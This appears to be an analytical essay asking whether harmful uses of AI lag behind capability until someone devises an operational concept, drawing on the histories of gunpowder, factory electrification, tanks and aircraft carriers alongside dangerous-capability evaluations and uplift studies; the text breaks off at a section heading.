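# Do dangerous uses of AI lag behind capabilities until someone works out how to use them?

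## Capability, operational concept and the gap between them

Technologies often exist for years before anyone finds an effective way to use them. Economists have described such delays in industry, and military historians in war. People who assess the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) need to know whether serious harm follows soon after an AI system becomes capable of helping someone cause it, or only once somebody has worked out how to use the system that way. If there is usually a delay, a few years without serious harm after a new capability appears are weak evidence that the capability is harmless.

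Gunpowder took about 150 years to go from recipe to effective use in sieges. Andrew Krepinevich, an American defence analyst, describes the delay in *Cavalry to Computer*, a 1994 essay in The National Interest. Roger Bacon's recipe for gunpowder dates from 1267. Cannon appeared on European battlefields in significant numbers some sixty years later, but for almost a century after that, besieged cities typically surrendered because they ran out of supplies. In the 1420s, many more began to surrender because gunfire had wrecked their defences.

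A long delay before a technology is put to some use does not by itself show that nobody had thought of the use. Commanders probably did not need 150 years to think of knocking down walls with cannon, but they lacked a gun that could do it at an affordable price. Over that period, founders lengthened the barrels, which made the guns more accurate and more powerful. Cheaper iron cut the cost of a cannon by about a third, and corning, a new way of preparing the powder, made the guns more powerful and cheaper to fire.

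### The terms and the three dates

A *capability* is something people could make a technology do if they tried, whether or not anyone has. A system can therefore have capabilities that nobody has noticed. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) calls this "capability overhang". Its example is GPT-3, an early large language model (a system that produces text in reply to text). GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to write out intermediate steps could greatly improve its performance. Under the definition used here, GPT-3 was capable of the better performance from the start, though people could establish that only in hindsight.

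An *operational concept* is a workable idea of how to combine a capability with people, tools and a target to reach an aim. For example, by the 1550s a musket could pierce plate armour at a hundred metres, but it was slow to reload. In the 1590s the Dutch gave up tight squares of pikemen and drew up their troops in long lines, so that one rank could fire while the others moved back to reload. Firing by ranks was an operational concept, rather than just a goal like "fire faster", because a commander could order it the next morning and see whether it worked.

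The new lines could be used nearly the next morning, but not immediately, because they required considerable drill. Drill here is a *complement*, meaning something that a use needs besides the technology. A payment system, a road network or a skilled workforce can also be a complement.

The *lag* is the time from the first of three dates to the last. The capability date is when someone could first have done the thing. The concept date is when someone first set out how to exploit it, and the use date is when someone first exploited it effectively. The lag therefore has two parts:

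lag = (concept date − capability date) + (use date − concept date)

For the musket, the first part runs from the 1550s to the 1590s. The second runs to the Thirty Years' War of 1618 to 1648, when, in Krepinevich's account, the Swedish king Gustavus Adolphus brought the new way of fighting to full effect. If missing ideas hold a technology back, the first part should be long and the second short. The first part can also be negative, because people sometimes describe a use long before any machine can perform it. In such cases, a missing idea did not cause the delay.

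All three dates are hard to fix. The use date depends on where one sets the bar for "effectively". For cannon, a low bar gives the 1320s and a high one the 1420s. The concept date is even harder to fix, at least for harmful uses, because people who plan crimes seldom publish their plans. *The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) separates whether a system can serve a malicious purpose at all, how well it does so, and whether anyone uses it that way in practice. It warns of selection effects in the evidence on actual use, because malicious users try to stay hidden. The true date may therefore be earlier than the first known plan or attack, but not later.

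### Four explanations for a gap

Suppose a capability has existed for ten years and nobody has used it for some harmful end that it would serve. There are at least four possible explanations:

1. Nobody had the idea.
2. A complement was missing.
3. No organisation could carry the idea out.
4. Nobody with the means wanted to.

Of the possible explanations for a delay, only "nobody had the idea" fits the strict form of the thesis. It requires that people wanted the result and had everything they needed to get it, but didn't see how. If one of the other explanations is right, the idea may have been available for years, and finding it earlier would have changed nothing.

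The distinction matters because the gaps close at different speeds. Ideas are very easy to copy, so where only an idea is missing, the gap may close within weeks of the first demonstration, and outsiders may get no warning. Sometimes even knowing that something is possible is enough. Shevlane and colleagues repeat a remark about the nuclear bomb, that no secret of the 1940s was worth more than the fact that such a weapon could work. A payment network takes longer to build, and people can watch it grow. Organisations tend to change slowly. Motives are harder to generalise about, since a single new group with unusual aims can suddenly introduce one.

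Each of the four explanations would leave different evidence. If the idea was missing, there should be people who had the motive, equipment and staff but used a worse method. After the first success, others should copy it quickly with equipment they already owned. An old memorandum setting out the same plan, or a failed attempt from years before, would count heavily against this explanation.

If a missing complement caused the delay, we would expect to find old plans and failed attempts, then success soon after the complement arrived, perhaps by several unconnected groups at about the same time. Testing the organisational explanation requires comparing actors, such as two armies or two gangs that have similar equipment and have heard of the same idea, when only one makes it work. The reason should lie in how the unsuccessful one was run, such as who controlled the budget or whose career the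 change would have ended. Strong evidence for motive would be a capable group that knew of the use and declined it, followed by a change in someone's aims while the technology and shared knowledge stayed the same.

The evidence will often fit more than one explanation. Missing ideas and missing motives are the hardest to tell apart, because people rarely look for ways to do things they don't want to do. If nobody had a motive, a historian will find no early plans, just as the strict thesis predicts, even though anyone with a motive might have had the idea within a month. A good idea also looks obvious afterwards, which makes it easy to underestimate how long people went without it.

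### Krepinevich's four elements

The best-known scheme for thinking about such gaps comes from the study of war. After the quick American victory in the 1991 Gulf War, defence analysts argued over whether new technology was about to transform warfare. Krepinevich responded by surveying as many as ten "military revolutions" since the fourteenth century. A military revolution is a change in the character of conflict that makes armed forces dramatically more effective, often by a factor of ten or more. It has four elements: technological change, systems development, operational innovation and organisational adaptation. Krepinevich says each is necessary but not sufficient.

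The elements map onto the four explanations fairly well, though not one to one.

| Krepinevich's element | Example | What its absence would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Technological change | Gunpowder | There is no capability yet, so there is no gap to explain |
| Systems development | Cheaper cannon with longer barrels | A complement was missing, or the capability itself had not arrived |
| Operational innovation | Musketeers who fire by ranks | Nobody had the idea |
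| Organisational adaptation | Artillery siege trains, a new kind of unit | No organisation could carry the idea out |
| No matching element | | Nobody with the means wanted to |

Systems development is the hardest row to classify. A gun with a longer barrel is partly a better technology and partly a complement that the technology needed before it was useful, and the choice between the two can shift the capability date by a century. Complements also extend well beyond military equipment. Krepinevich mentions better roads and maps, which let Napoleon's armies march in separate columns and still meet for battle.

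The empty cell in the last row matters more. Krepinevich does discuss motive, but as an influence on pace, since the speed of a revolution depends in part on how hard the major powers are competing. At one point he goes further and says that perceptions of likely enemies determine, "more than anything else", whether and when armed forces fully exploit a revolution. It is reasonable to assume some motive among great powers with rivals, but much less reasonable among the millions of people with access to a chatbot, so an account of misuse has to treat motive separately.

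If every element is necessary, it makes more sense to ask which arrived last than which caused the revolution. The idea of firing by ranks would have done the Dutch little good in 1500, before there were muskets that could pierce armour. The strict thesis is that the idea tends to arrive last.

Krepinevich's history supports that claim only in part. The essay's first lesson is that all the major armed forces acquired the new technologies fairly quickly, and that those who failed to profit had typically failed "to create new operational concepts and build new organizations". This is good evidence that technology alone does not determine who profits. It is weaker evidence for the strict thesis, because it does not distinguish armies that lacked the idea from those that had it but could not reorganise. Other analysts of the period did not separate the two either. Jeffrey Cooper, writing in the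 same year, reported that almost everyone in the American debate accepted the four elements, but that few agreed on their order of priority or on which was the driver.

The sample is also limited to revolutions that happened. It leaves out technologies for which nobody ever found a military use, and ideas that worked at once and caused no delay worth writing about. A survey of this kind can therefore show what obstacles looked like where they arose, but not how common they are.

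### Evaluations and uplift studies

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can perform tasks that would help cause serious harm. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the usual steps. Researchers begin with a threat model, which specifies who might cause a harm, by what route and with what resources. They choose tasks to represent the capabilities that the route requires, and they try to get the model to score highly on them. They also set a threshold score at which misuse could occur. The company typically uses the result to argue that a model lacks the necessary capabilities and so needs no safeguards against that misuse.

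*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), by Carter Musheno of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, calls a skill dangerous only if it materially weakens a constraint on some credible path to harm. Musheno uses "gate" for the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular actor, and "ladder" for the resources and expertise the actor can use to reach it. A state or a criminal gang already has part of the ladder, and an AI model may add to it. For instance, a model can explain how to enrich uranium, but it cannot supply the centrifuges. Most of what a model leaves missing is complementary resources or organisation.

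A lag would matter here because an evaluation, if it works, detects the capability date but not the other two. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for running such tests, states that dangerous capability is a potential, and that the resulting harm also depends on the user's intent and the setting in which the model operates. Shevlane and colleagues propose that developers treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would suffice for extreme harm, *assuming* that someone misuses it or that the model itself pursues harmful ends. That is a sensible precaution, but if the operational concept is still years away, anyone who reads a high score as a measure of present danger will overstate the danger. Understating it is the more worrying mistake, because the risk jumps when somebody finds the concept, while the model and its score stay the same. The score may even have been low all along, if the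 evaluators had not thought of that route and so had not tested it.

Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, define an uplift study as one that measures how much access to an AI system changes human performance on a task, relative to a control group. Most are randomised controlled trials, which assign access to the AI by chance. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), for example, one group of novices had language models, training in how to use them, and the internet, while the other had the internet with all known AI tools blocked. Both groups worked in a laboratory in four-hour sessions, five days a week, over eight weeks. The difference between their results estimates how much the AI added to what people could already do with a search engine. When the real task would be too dangerous, researchers use a safe substitute.

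*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) compares how leading organisations use the word "uplift", which has no settled meaning. Researchers at RAND, an American research institute, use it for any increase in human performance that comes from access to AI. The British government's AI safety institute means the help AI might give bad actors. OpenAI, when it uses the term at all, means the improvement from one version of a model to the next. Here it means a comparison between people with AI and people without it on a task related to harm.

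Uplift studies come closer to real use than tests of a model alone, but a lag would distort them in much the same way. The organisers choose the task, so participants start with an aim and often with a route that a real attacker might never have thought of. A large effect could therefore overstate what attackers will do this year. A small effect could also mislead. One of the practitioners whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed complained that people conflate how well people use AI for a task now with how well they would use it a few years after launch, when they have become much better at it. A trial measures current use, but a decision to release a model, especially one that the developer cannot recall, depends a good deal on how well people will use it later.

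Some evidence suggests that the gap exists in practice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that benchmark results alone do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in the world. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026), which reviews abuse reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, finds that attackers mostly use language models to speed up what they were already doing and rarely for novel attacks. This could be because better uses exist and nobody has found them yet, or because the old methods still work well enough that few attackers have reason to search for new ones.

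## Electric motors in factories, 1880s to 1920s

Electricity is the best-known example of a technology that took decades to raise productivity. Thomas Edison first sold electric power in 1882, and a factory probably first used it to drive machinery a year later, but productivity in American manufacturing did not jump until the 1920s. The economic historian Paul David made the case famous in "The Dynamo and the Computer" (1990). David wanted to explain a puzzle that the economist Robert Solow had described in 1987: "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics."

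David answered that computers, like dynamos (machines that generate electric current), would raise productivity only after firms had rebuilt much else around them. Both are *general-purpose technologies*, meaning that many sectors use them, they keep improving, and they prompt further inventions. In *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (2000), David restated the argument and estimated that such rebuilding typically takes decades.

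### From one shaft to many motors

Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, traced the move to electric motors through the engineering journals of the period. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned metal shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. All the shafts turned all day, however few machines were working, and turning them took between a third and three quarters of the engine's power. If the engine or a shaft broke, a whole room stopped, and sometimes the whole factory.

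In the first electric factories, owners replaced the steam engine with a large motor and left the shafts, belts and machines where they were. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor in the basement drove 1,200 looms. Small workshops could save money this way because small steam engines wasted fuel, but in 1891 large plants could still drive their machines more cheaply with steam.

Group drive, which an engineer named H. C. Spaulding proposed in 1891, came next. It divided the machines into groups, each with its own motor and a short shaft. The first large plant to work this way was probably General Electric's own in Schenectady, New York, where 43 motors turned about a mile of shafting. Managers could now shut down one department while the others kept running. Architects also gained some freedom in layout, and in 1897 the Keating Wheel Company built a factory with shops in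 six wings at right angles to the main building. Group drive typically cut coal use by 20 to 25 per cent, but this made little difference to the cost of a product, because fuel was only about 0.5 to 3 per cent of it.

Unit drive, the last step, put a motor on each machine and did away with the shafts. Factories could then arrange machines in the order the work passed through them and run overhead cranes where the belts had been. A broken motor stopped only one machine. In 1901 Professor F. B. Crocker of Columbia University summarised manufacturers' reports that output often rose by 20 or 30 per cent with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. These were the manufacturers' own estimates, but the gains were far larger than any possible saving on coal. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed electric drive even if it had needed several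 times the power of shafts and belts.

| Arrangement | Main period | Electric motors' share of the capacity for driving machinery |
|---|---|---|
| One large motor turns the old shafts | 1883 to the late 1890s | Under 0.5% in 1889, under 5% in 1899 |
| One motor for each group of machines | Late 1890s to the First World War | 11% in 1904, about 25% in 1909, 53% in 1919 |
| One motor on each machine | 1920s | 78% in 1929 |

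The percentages, from Devine and David, cover motors in every arrangement. Nobody collected full figures on how factories distributed power internally, so Devine dated the arrangements from textbooks, technical debates and the design of machine tools.

Productivity growth sped up only at the end of this period. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) reports that total factor productivity in American manufacturing, which compares output with the labour and capital used, grew by less than 1 per cent a year for about three decades, and then by more than 5 per cent a year between 1919 and 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 major industry groups, which points to a common cause rather than a few lucky inventions. David's statistical work linked the surge to the spread of unit drive in particular.

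Changes in the labour market were another common cause of the productivity surge. Mass immigration from Europe stopped during the First World War, and Congress then restricted it. Relative to other prices, industrial wages were 50 to 70 per cent higher after 1920 than ten years before, and employers became more careful about whom they hired and kept. David and Wright attribute the surge to the combination of these changes and electrification, so its timing doesn't show exactly when factories learned to use electricity.

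### The new layout, old plants and cheap power

Manufacturers do seem to have been held back partly by a missing idea. Spaulding complained in 1891 that they did not yet see electricity as a way to distribute power *inside* a factory. Two years later, three companies bid to power a textile mill in Columbia, South Carolina. Two proposed large motors to turn the line shafts. The third, General Electric, proposed seventeen smaller motors on the ceiling, each driving its own group of machines, and won with the most expensive bid. The losing firms had good reason to offer a better design and apparently did not think of one, although General Electric also used a newer type of motor. Devine concludes that a change of viewpoint came before the gains and continued alongside them.

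But engineers soon had the idea. In 1895 members of the American Institute of Electrical Engineers were already debating whether every tool should have its own motor, an arrangement called unit drive, and one speaker predicted that clear headroom would transform the handling of materials. By 1904 most observers expected unit drive to prevail for nearly all large tools. Salesmen promoted it too, and from 1905 the Detroit Edison Company lent motors to manufacturers and did the engineering and installation for free. Yet unit drive did not become the usual arrangement until about twenty years later.

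David and Wright attribute most of the slow adoption before the 1920s to sunk capital, because it did not pay to scrap a steam plant that still worked. If they are right, firms putting up new buildings should have switched before firms with old ones, and they did. Devine found that electric utilities had much less success winning over manufacturers who already generated their own power than those building new plants. Both groups could read the same journals and hear the same sales talk, so ignorance does not explain the difference. As late as 1962, one shoe factory in Maine still used electric motors to turn its line shafts.

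It is harder to tell how much the price of power mattered. Wengenroth (1993), in *How They Won the Market*, points out that where steam was already established, electricity could hardly compete on energy costs and had to offer something steam could not. Since energy was a small part of total costs, cheaper current could not have directly produced the gains of the 1920s. It did help firms that could not afford a generating plant to electrify. In 1909, 64 per cent of the motor capacity in factories ran on electricity made on site, but by 1919 utilities supplied 57 per cent. Between those years, steam turbines made large power stations much cheaper to run. Utility rates fell substantially in real terms from about 1914 to 1917, when, according to David and Wright, electrification gained momentum.

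Unit drive also needed suitable machines. In 1901 toolmakers did not generally build machines to connect directly to a motor, and a 1928 textbook still described making the motor part of the tool as only a "trend". Motors were a further expense, because unit drive often needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive. Each motor had to handle its own machine's heaviest load, whereas a shared motor had to handle only the average load of its group, plus a margin.

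### How long other technologies took

Electricity was not exceptionally slow to spread. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) estimated when 166 countries adopted 15 technologies over the last two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, and they adopted newer technologies faster than older ones.

In Comin and Hobijn's 2008 draft, the average lag was still 47 years and the median was 35. Steamships and railways took about a century to reach half of the countries, while personal computers and the internet took less than 15 years. The average lag fell by 4.3 years for every decade later that a technology was invented. Some of this decline could be an artefact, because the data end in 2003, too early for recent inventions to show long lags. But the trend was almost as steep among technologies invented before 1950, for which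 this matters less. *How do new technologies diffuse*, a later working paper from the World Intellectual Property Organization, estimated an average lag of 41 years for 31 technologies in 139 countries and again found that lags had declined.

Comin and Hobijn estimated these dates from the shape of each country's usage curve, with the United States as the template, and got plausible and precise results for 836 of 1,278 pairs of country and technology. More importantly for the question of misuse, their lag runs from the invention of a technology to its arrival in a given country. A country could get the telephone forty years late even though people elsewhere already knew how to use it.

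### Why attackers need not wait for adoption

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply this kind of history to AI, leaving military AI aside. They distinguish invention, innovation and diffusion. A review in Jotwell, a journal of legal scholarship, gives an example from legal work. Creating a new language model is invention, building a better legal research tool on it is innovation, and persuading large numbers of law firms to use the tool is diffusion. According to the review, Narayanan and Kapoor count most advances in generative AI so far as invention, with a little innovation, and think diffusion is still distant.

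The American economy in 2026 still looked much as this view predicts. In an essay that year for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan cite the evidence that persuaded the writer Derek Thompson, who disagrees with them about AI's dangers. Growth had been about average, unemployment was below 5 per cent, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that seemed vulnerable to automation. These figures measure AI's effects rather than its use, and access to AI spreads far more quickly. Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that the models available to the public are at most a few months behind the most advanced ones.

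They write that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption" before doing harm, so they do not conclude that misuse will be slow as well.

They are right that the economic argument does not carry over, because it is about an average. Productivity statistics move only after many firms have bought a product, changed how their staff work and dealt with regulators. A serious attack can require only one success, and the attacker may have no old plant to write off and no regulator to satisfy. The comparable event in factories is the first few plants getting more output from electric drive, not the national productivity surge twenty years later. Slow adoption could even help attackers, because schools, hospitals and small government agencies, which Kapoor and Narayanan list among the poorly defended, have to go through the usual slow process to adopt AI-assisted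 defences.

Attackers may still face a delay. Those who can act alone or in small groups don't need an organisation to adopt AI, which removes one of the four explanations for a lag, but they may still lack an idea for using it or a complement to it. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves make the point about complements for biological attacks, which require materials, specialised equipment and practical know-how that AI does not supply.

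Kapoor and Narayanan analyse misuse in terms of the *offence-defence balance* (whether attackers or defenders gain more from a capability) and *resilience* (a system's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it). Their main example is software that automatically searches for security flaws. These tools have for years worked on a scale that no human can match, and anyone can download them. They still became mainly defensive tools, because defenders could run them too and had better access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the internet's early years went less smoothly, when 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. They recommend building resilience through measures such as paying people who report flaws and screening orders for synthetic biology products, but concede that governments have so far done little.

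This argument is about how much damage attackers do once they use a capability, not how long they take to start, so it would hold even if the lag were a week. It is also more convincing for software, where defenders can often fix a flaw and distribute the fix, than for biology, where they have to block an attack at one of its later steps.

### The three dates

The capability is best dated to 1885, when Frank Sprague introduced the first reliable and efficient motors of more than one horsepower. The concept dates from 1895 at the latest, when engineers were debating whether to give every tool its own motor, an arrangement called unit drive. Some manufacturers were reporting large gains by 1901, but unit drive became common, and national productivity surged, only in the 1920s. The lag from capability to first effective use was therefore about 16 years (10 to the concept and 6 more to use),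 and the lag to widespread use was about 40 years (10 to the concept and 30 more to use).

The manufacturers whom Crocker quoted in 1901 had made their gains without the assembly line, which Ford's Highland Park plant perfected just before the First World War. Highland Park also used a mixture of group and unit drive. Both facts weigh against dating the concept to the assembly line, though one could argue for that later date. If the assembly line was the decisive idea, working out how to use electric motors took almost thirty years and the spread only about ten.

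Missing complements, namely cheap purchased power and machine tools designed for motors, best explain the forty-year lag. Sunk capital counts as a lack of motive, since owners of working steam plants knew of the better arrangement but did not want to pay for a new factory to get it. A missing idea can explain at most the first ten years, and probably not all of those, because motors were still improving. If the lag is counted only to 1901, those ten years are more than half of it, so the strict thesis explains the first successful factories better than it explains industry as a whole.

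## Tanks and aircraft carriers between the world wars

Armed forces had a stronger motive than factory owners to find the best use of new technology quickly. An army that used its new weapons badly could lose a war, while a mill owner who kept an old steam plant running in 1910 gave up some profit. Armed forces still took more than twenty years to find the best use of the tank and the aircraft carrier. During that time, several rival countries had much the same machines but used them very differently, so we can ask what the slower ones lacked.

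### Tanks from the Somme to Sedan

The British army first sent tanks into battle on 15 September 1916, on the Somme. They weighed 28 tons and rarely moved faster than four miles an hour. They were meant to crush barbed wire and silence machine guns so that infantry could reach the enemy's trenches. At Cambrai, on 20 November 1917, the army used them in large numbers on dry, chalky ground that suited them. J. F. C. Fuller, a staff officer in the Tank Corps, helped plan the attack. The Western Front Association's *General J.F.C. Fuller* describes his plan as having plenty of artillery support but no long preliminary bombardment, which would have warned the defenders. The tanks broke into the Hindenburg Line, one of the strongest German positions, on the first day. By nightfall about 180 tanks were out of action, more from breaking down or getting stuck than from German fire, and the British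 could not exploit the gap before German reserves arrived.

Fuller concluded that the main problem had become how to keep moving after breaking the front. In 1918 he proposed what became known as Plan 1919. Fast tanks, supported by aircraft, would drive through the front and attack the enemy's headquarters and communications, leaving the troops in the trenches with nobody to direct them. The National Interest's *Germany Almost Became The Victim of the World's First Blitzkrieg* credits Fuller with seeing that tanks could decide a whole campaign, when most soldiers still saw them as a way to advance a few miles. The war ended before anyone could try the plan, and the tanks of 1918 could not have carried it out anyway. It depended on the Medium D, a tank designed to reach about 20 miles an hour, which had not yet been built.

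Britain kept its lead for another decade. In 1927, when the Treaty of Versailles still forbade Germany to own tanks, the British army combined tanks, armoured cars and self-propelled guns in an Experimental Mechanised Force, a forerunner of the armoured division. The army broke the force up within two years. Germany created its first three armoured divisions in October 1935. Each combined tanks with motorised infantry, artillery and engineers, so that the whole division could keep up with its tanks. At about the same time, France was forming its own fast, self-contained armoured forces, the mechanised cavalry divisions.

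Soon after the French defeat in 1940, the French General Staff studied how the Germans had used such divisions. The US Army's Military Intelligence Service published the analysis as *The German Armored Army* (1942). According to the study, the Allies of the First World War had used tanks only to break through the enemy's front, while German generals wanted to use them afterward to disrupt reserves and rear areas so badly that the enemy could not form a new line. This is very close to Fuller's idea. The defeated French staff had an obvious interest in crediting the Germans with a brilliant plan, but the study also quotes a 1936 statement on tank attacks by the German tank commander Heinz Guderian, so it does not rest on hindsight alone.

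In May 1940 the Allies had more tanks than Germany. The history blog Chris Intel Corner (2013), citing the German historian Karl-Heinz Frieser, lists 3,254 French tanks on the north-eastern front, 310 British tanks with 330 more on the way, about 270 Belgian tanks, and 40 Dutch armoured vehicles, for a total of 4,204. Germany attacked with about 2,400.

The German tanks were also no better on the whole. Most were Panzer Is, which carried only two machine guns, or Panzer IIs, which had a 20-millimetre gun. Allied tanks with guns of 37 millimetres or more outgunned both. Germany had better medium tanks, but Zaloga points out in *German Tanks in France 1940* that there were relatively few of them. The Germans lost 839 tanks in May and June, about a third of the force they started with, so they can't have won because their tanks were hard to destroy.

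The two sides differed mainly in how they used their tanks. France spread many of its tanks among infantry units, while Germany put its own into ten armoured divisions. Germany sent seven of these through the wooded hills of the Ardennes, where the French expected no major attack. They crossed the river Meuse near Sedan on 13 May and reached the Channel a week later, cutting off the Allied armies in Belgium.

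Radios mattered as well as guns, armour and numbers. Quarterly Review's *Victory in the West 1940* notes that German tanks carried radios, on Guderian's orders, and that the French were short of them. Radios were a complement that the German way of fighting needed, because they let units change plans while moving. The German air force, which bombed the French positions at Sedan for hours before the crossing, was another. France could have bought more radios, so the shortage is better evidence of what its army thought tanks were for than of a technical limit.

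### Frieser and Biddle on the victory of 1940

In *Blitzkrieg-Legende*, Frieser (2022, first published 1995) denies that Germany planned the campaign as a "blitzkrieg", or lightning war. German leaders expected years of fighting, as in the First World War, and planned the economy and the army for it. In the English edition, *The Blitzkrieg Legend* (2013), Frieser adds that both sides had sound military systems and plans, and that a German victory was not inevitable. The course of the campaign supports this. After the crossing at Sedan, Guderian's superiors ordered the tanks to halt until the infantry caught up, but he found ways to keep going.

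Frieser's evidence is strongest against the claim that Germany had a national strategy of short wars, since a government that expected to win in six weeks would not have prepared its economy for six years of war. It is weaker against the claim that some of the generals held an operational concept, since someone had to put radios in the tanks and decide, in 1935, to build divisions that could move independently. The high command seems to have lacked confidence that the concept would work on such a scale. If so, the most effective use of tanks came before the army as a whole had accepted the idea behind it, and anyone who looked for an agreed German doctrine in early 1940 would have missed what was coming.

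Stephen Biddle, an American political scientist, has a broader objection. In *Military Power* (2004), he argues that the outcomes of battles depend on force employment, meaning how armies use the troops and weapons they have, and that the most effective methods, which he calls the "modern system", have changed little since 1918. Attackers advance in small, dispersed groups, use cover, and time their artillery to keep defenders' heads down. Defenders arrange their positions in depth and hold back reserves. German troops used these methods of attack to break through the British front in March 1918 with hardly any tanks. In Operation Goodwood, in July 1944, British commanders massed three armoured divisions and had command of the air, but failed to break through a deep German defence in Normandy. On this view, German tanks got through at Sedan because the defence was thin and French reserves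 came up late, and the same attack might well have failed against a deep defence.

Neither battle completely isolates the effect of force employment. Thick fog, for example, also helped the Germans on the first morning in March 1918. But the British failure at Goodwood is hard to explain if massing tanks was the decisive idea, because the British had copied the idea by then and had more tanks than the defenders. If Biddle is right, both sides knew the essential methods in 1940, and France fell because its army had not trained and organised itself to apply them where the attack came.

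### Carrier strikes on the game board

Britain also led at sea. Forces News' *HMS Argus* describes the ship, which entered service in 1918, as the first true aircraft carrier. Aircraft could take off from and land on its long flat deck. The Royal Navy mainly wanted aircraft to scout for the enemy and to tell battleships where their shells were falling.

During the First World War people tried many other uses for aircraft. Van Tol (1997), in *Military Innovation and Carrier Aviation*, observes that most began with a particular problem rather than with someone asking what an aeroplane might be good for. In 1915, for instance, British ships could not get through the Dardanelles to reach enemy ships at anchor, so airmen attacked the enemy ships with torpedoes. Between 1915 and 1917 an American officer, Henry Mustin, was already describing carrier aircraft as a force for striking ships and land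 targets.

Rear Admiral William Sims, president of the US Naval War College, gave the clearest early statement of the carrier's potential to a congressional committee in February 1921. *'A Fundamental Weapon'* (Horwood and Price, 2021) reconstructs the testimony. Sims thought the carrier might one day be more powerful than the battleship, because it could use its greater speed to stay out of range while its aircraft attacked. A fleet's destroyers could block enemy destroyers that came to launch torpedoes, but not aircraft approaching from several sides at once. The college planned to test the idea in a war game between two groups of its officers, one with most of the carriers and the other with the battleships.

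In 1921 such an attack from a carrier would have had little hope of success. That July, army bombers sank the captured German battleship *Ostfriesland* in a trial, but they flew from land and dropped 2,000-pound bombs. The joint army and navy report on the trials noted that, as far as anyone knew, no aircraft able to carry a bomb effective against a major ship had yet taken off from a carrier or landed on one. Torpedoes could sink ships, but van Tol calls aerial torpedo attacks in the 1920s almost suicidal against ships with anti-aircraft guns.

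The games let officers work on the concept anyway. Models on a large floor stood for ships, each with a speed, strength and gunnery value that the staff updated as they learned more about the real vessels. The navy's Bureau of Aeronautics supplied data about aircraft. Repeated play suggested that carriers strike in pulses, because a carrier that has launched its aircraft must recover and rearm them before striking again. The side that struck first therefore had a large advantage, and its best target was the enemy's carriers. Captain Joseph Reeves, head of the college's tactics department, concluded that the number of aircraft in the air at once was the key measure of strength. In 1925 Reeves took command of *Langley*, the navy's experimental carrier, and worked out how to launch and land many more aircraft.

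A game could show only what would follow if aircraft could sink ships, not whether they could. Sims admitted that the outcome would depend on the rules, which the college had yet to settle. The Americans also knew so little about Japanese naval aviation that they usually gave the imaginary Japanese fleet the same aircraft as their own.

### From the Panama exercise to the Pacific war

In January 1929 the US Navy tried the idea at sea in Fleet Problem IX, one of a series of very large exercises. One side had to disable the Panama Canal and the other had to defend it. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Fleet Problem IX*, this was the first test of an independent carrier task force. Reeves, by now a rear admiral, took the carrier *Saratoga* and a single cruiser away from the attacking battleships and approached by a roundabout route. Early on 26 January, 140 miles from the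 canal's southern entrance, *Saratoga* began launching 70 aircraft. They took the defenders completely by surprise, and the umpires ruled that they had destroyed the locks.

Defending battleships soon found *Saratoga* in fog and "sank" it, and a submarine then "sank" it again, but the umpires let the carrier continue. Admiral Henry Wiley, the commander of the US Fleet, worried about the dangers the carriers had faced. Admiral William Pratt, who led the attacking side, thought that knocking out the canal was worth the loss of a carrier.

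The exercise was good evidence that a carrier could reach a distant target undetected. It was much weaker evidence that carriers could replace battleships, because the targets were canal locks, which cannot move as ships can, and umpires decided the bomb damage.

In 1932 *Lexington* carried out a similar mock attack on Pearl Harbor. Jones (2026), in *Strategic Adaptation Under Fire*, finds that the official reports on both exercises focused more on operational shortcomings than on what carriers might achieve. As late as 1939, Admiral Ernest King issued guidance warning against using carriers for sustained strikes. Van Tol found no record of war games at Newport in the 1930s on how several carriers should fight together, and considers this puzzling because Reeves commanded the whole fleet by the middle of the decade.

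In *Winning a Future War*, Friedman (2018) rates the games more highly, judging that they contributed enormously and perhaps decisively to the navy's shift from battleships to carriers. Friedman adds in a Hoover Institution essay that comments on the 1933 game led the head of the navy to revise the plan for a Pacific war. Students at the equivalent British college heard one lecture on naval aviation. These findings are compatible if the games taught a generation of officers to take carriers seriously but gave them no tactics for using several at once.

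By 1940 carrier aircraft had improved enough to disable battleships. That November, 21 British Swordfish biplanes from the carrier *Illustrious* put three Italian battleships out of action in the harbour at Taranto. In December 1941 six Japanese carriers sent about 350 aircraft against Pearl Harbor. With its Pacific battleships sunk or damaged, the US Navy had to rely on its carriers. Their aircraft sank four Japanese carriers at Midway in June 1942, but Jones attributes the results of that year's battles to bold decisions, luck and improvisation more than to sound doctrine. The Americans lost *Wasp* and *Hornet* off Guadalcanal that autumn. Their carriers still operated alone or in loose pairs, and could not reliably control the fighters meant to protect them.

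Fixing these problems took about another year. In mid-1943 the Pacific Fleet issued a common doctrine so that commanders could move carriers between groups without retraining the crews. By early 1944, groups of carriers with better radios and radar displays could keep a continuous flow of aircraft over a target instead of striking in pulses, as they had before. Chester Nimitz, who commanded in the Pacific, later said that officers had played out the war so often at Newport that only the kamikaze attacks surprised them. But the losses of 1942 suggest that officers needed more than foresight to fight a carrier battle well.

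### Adoption capacity

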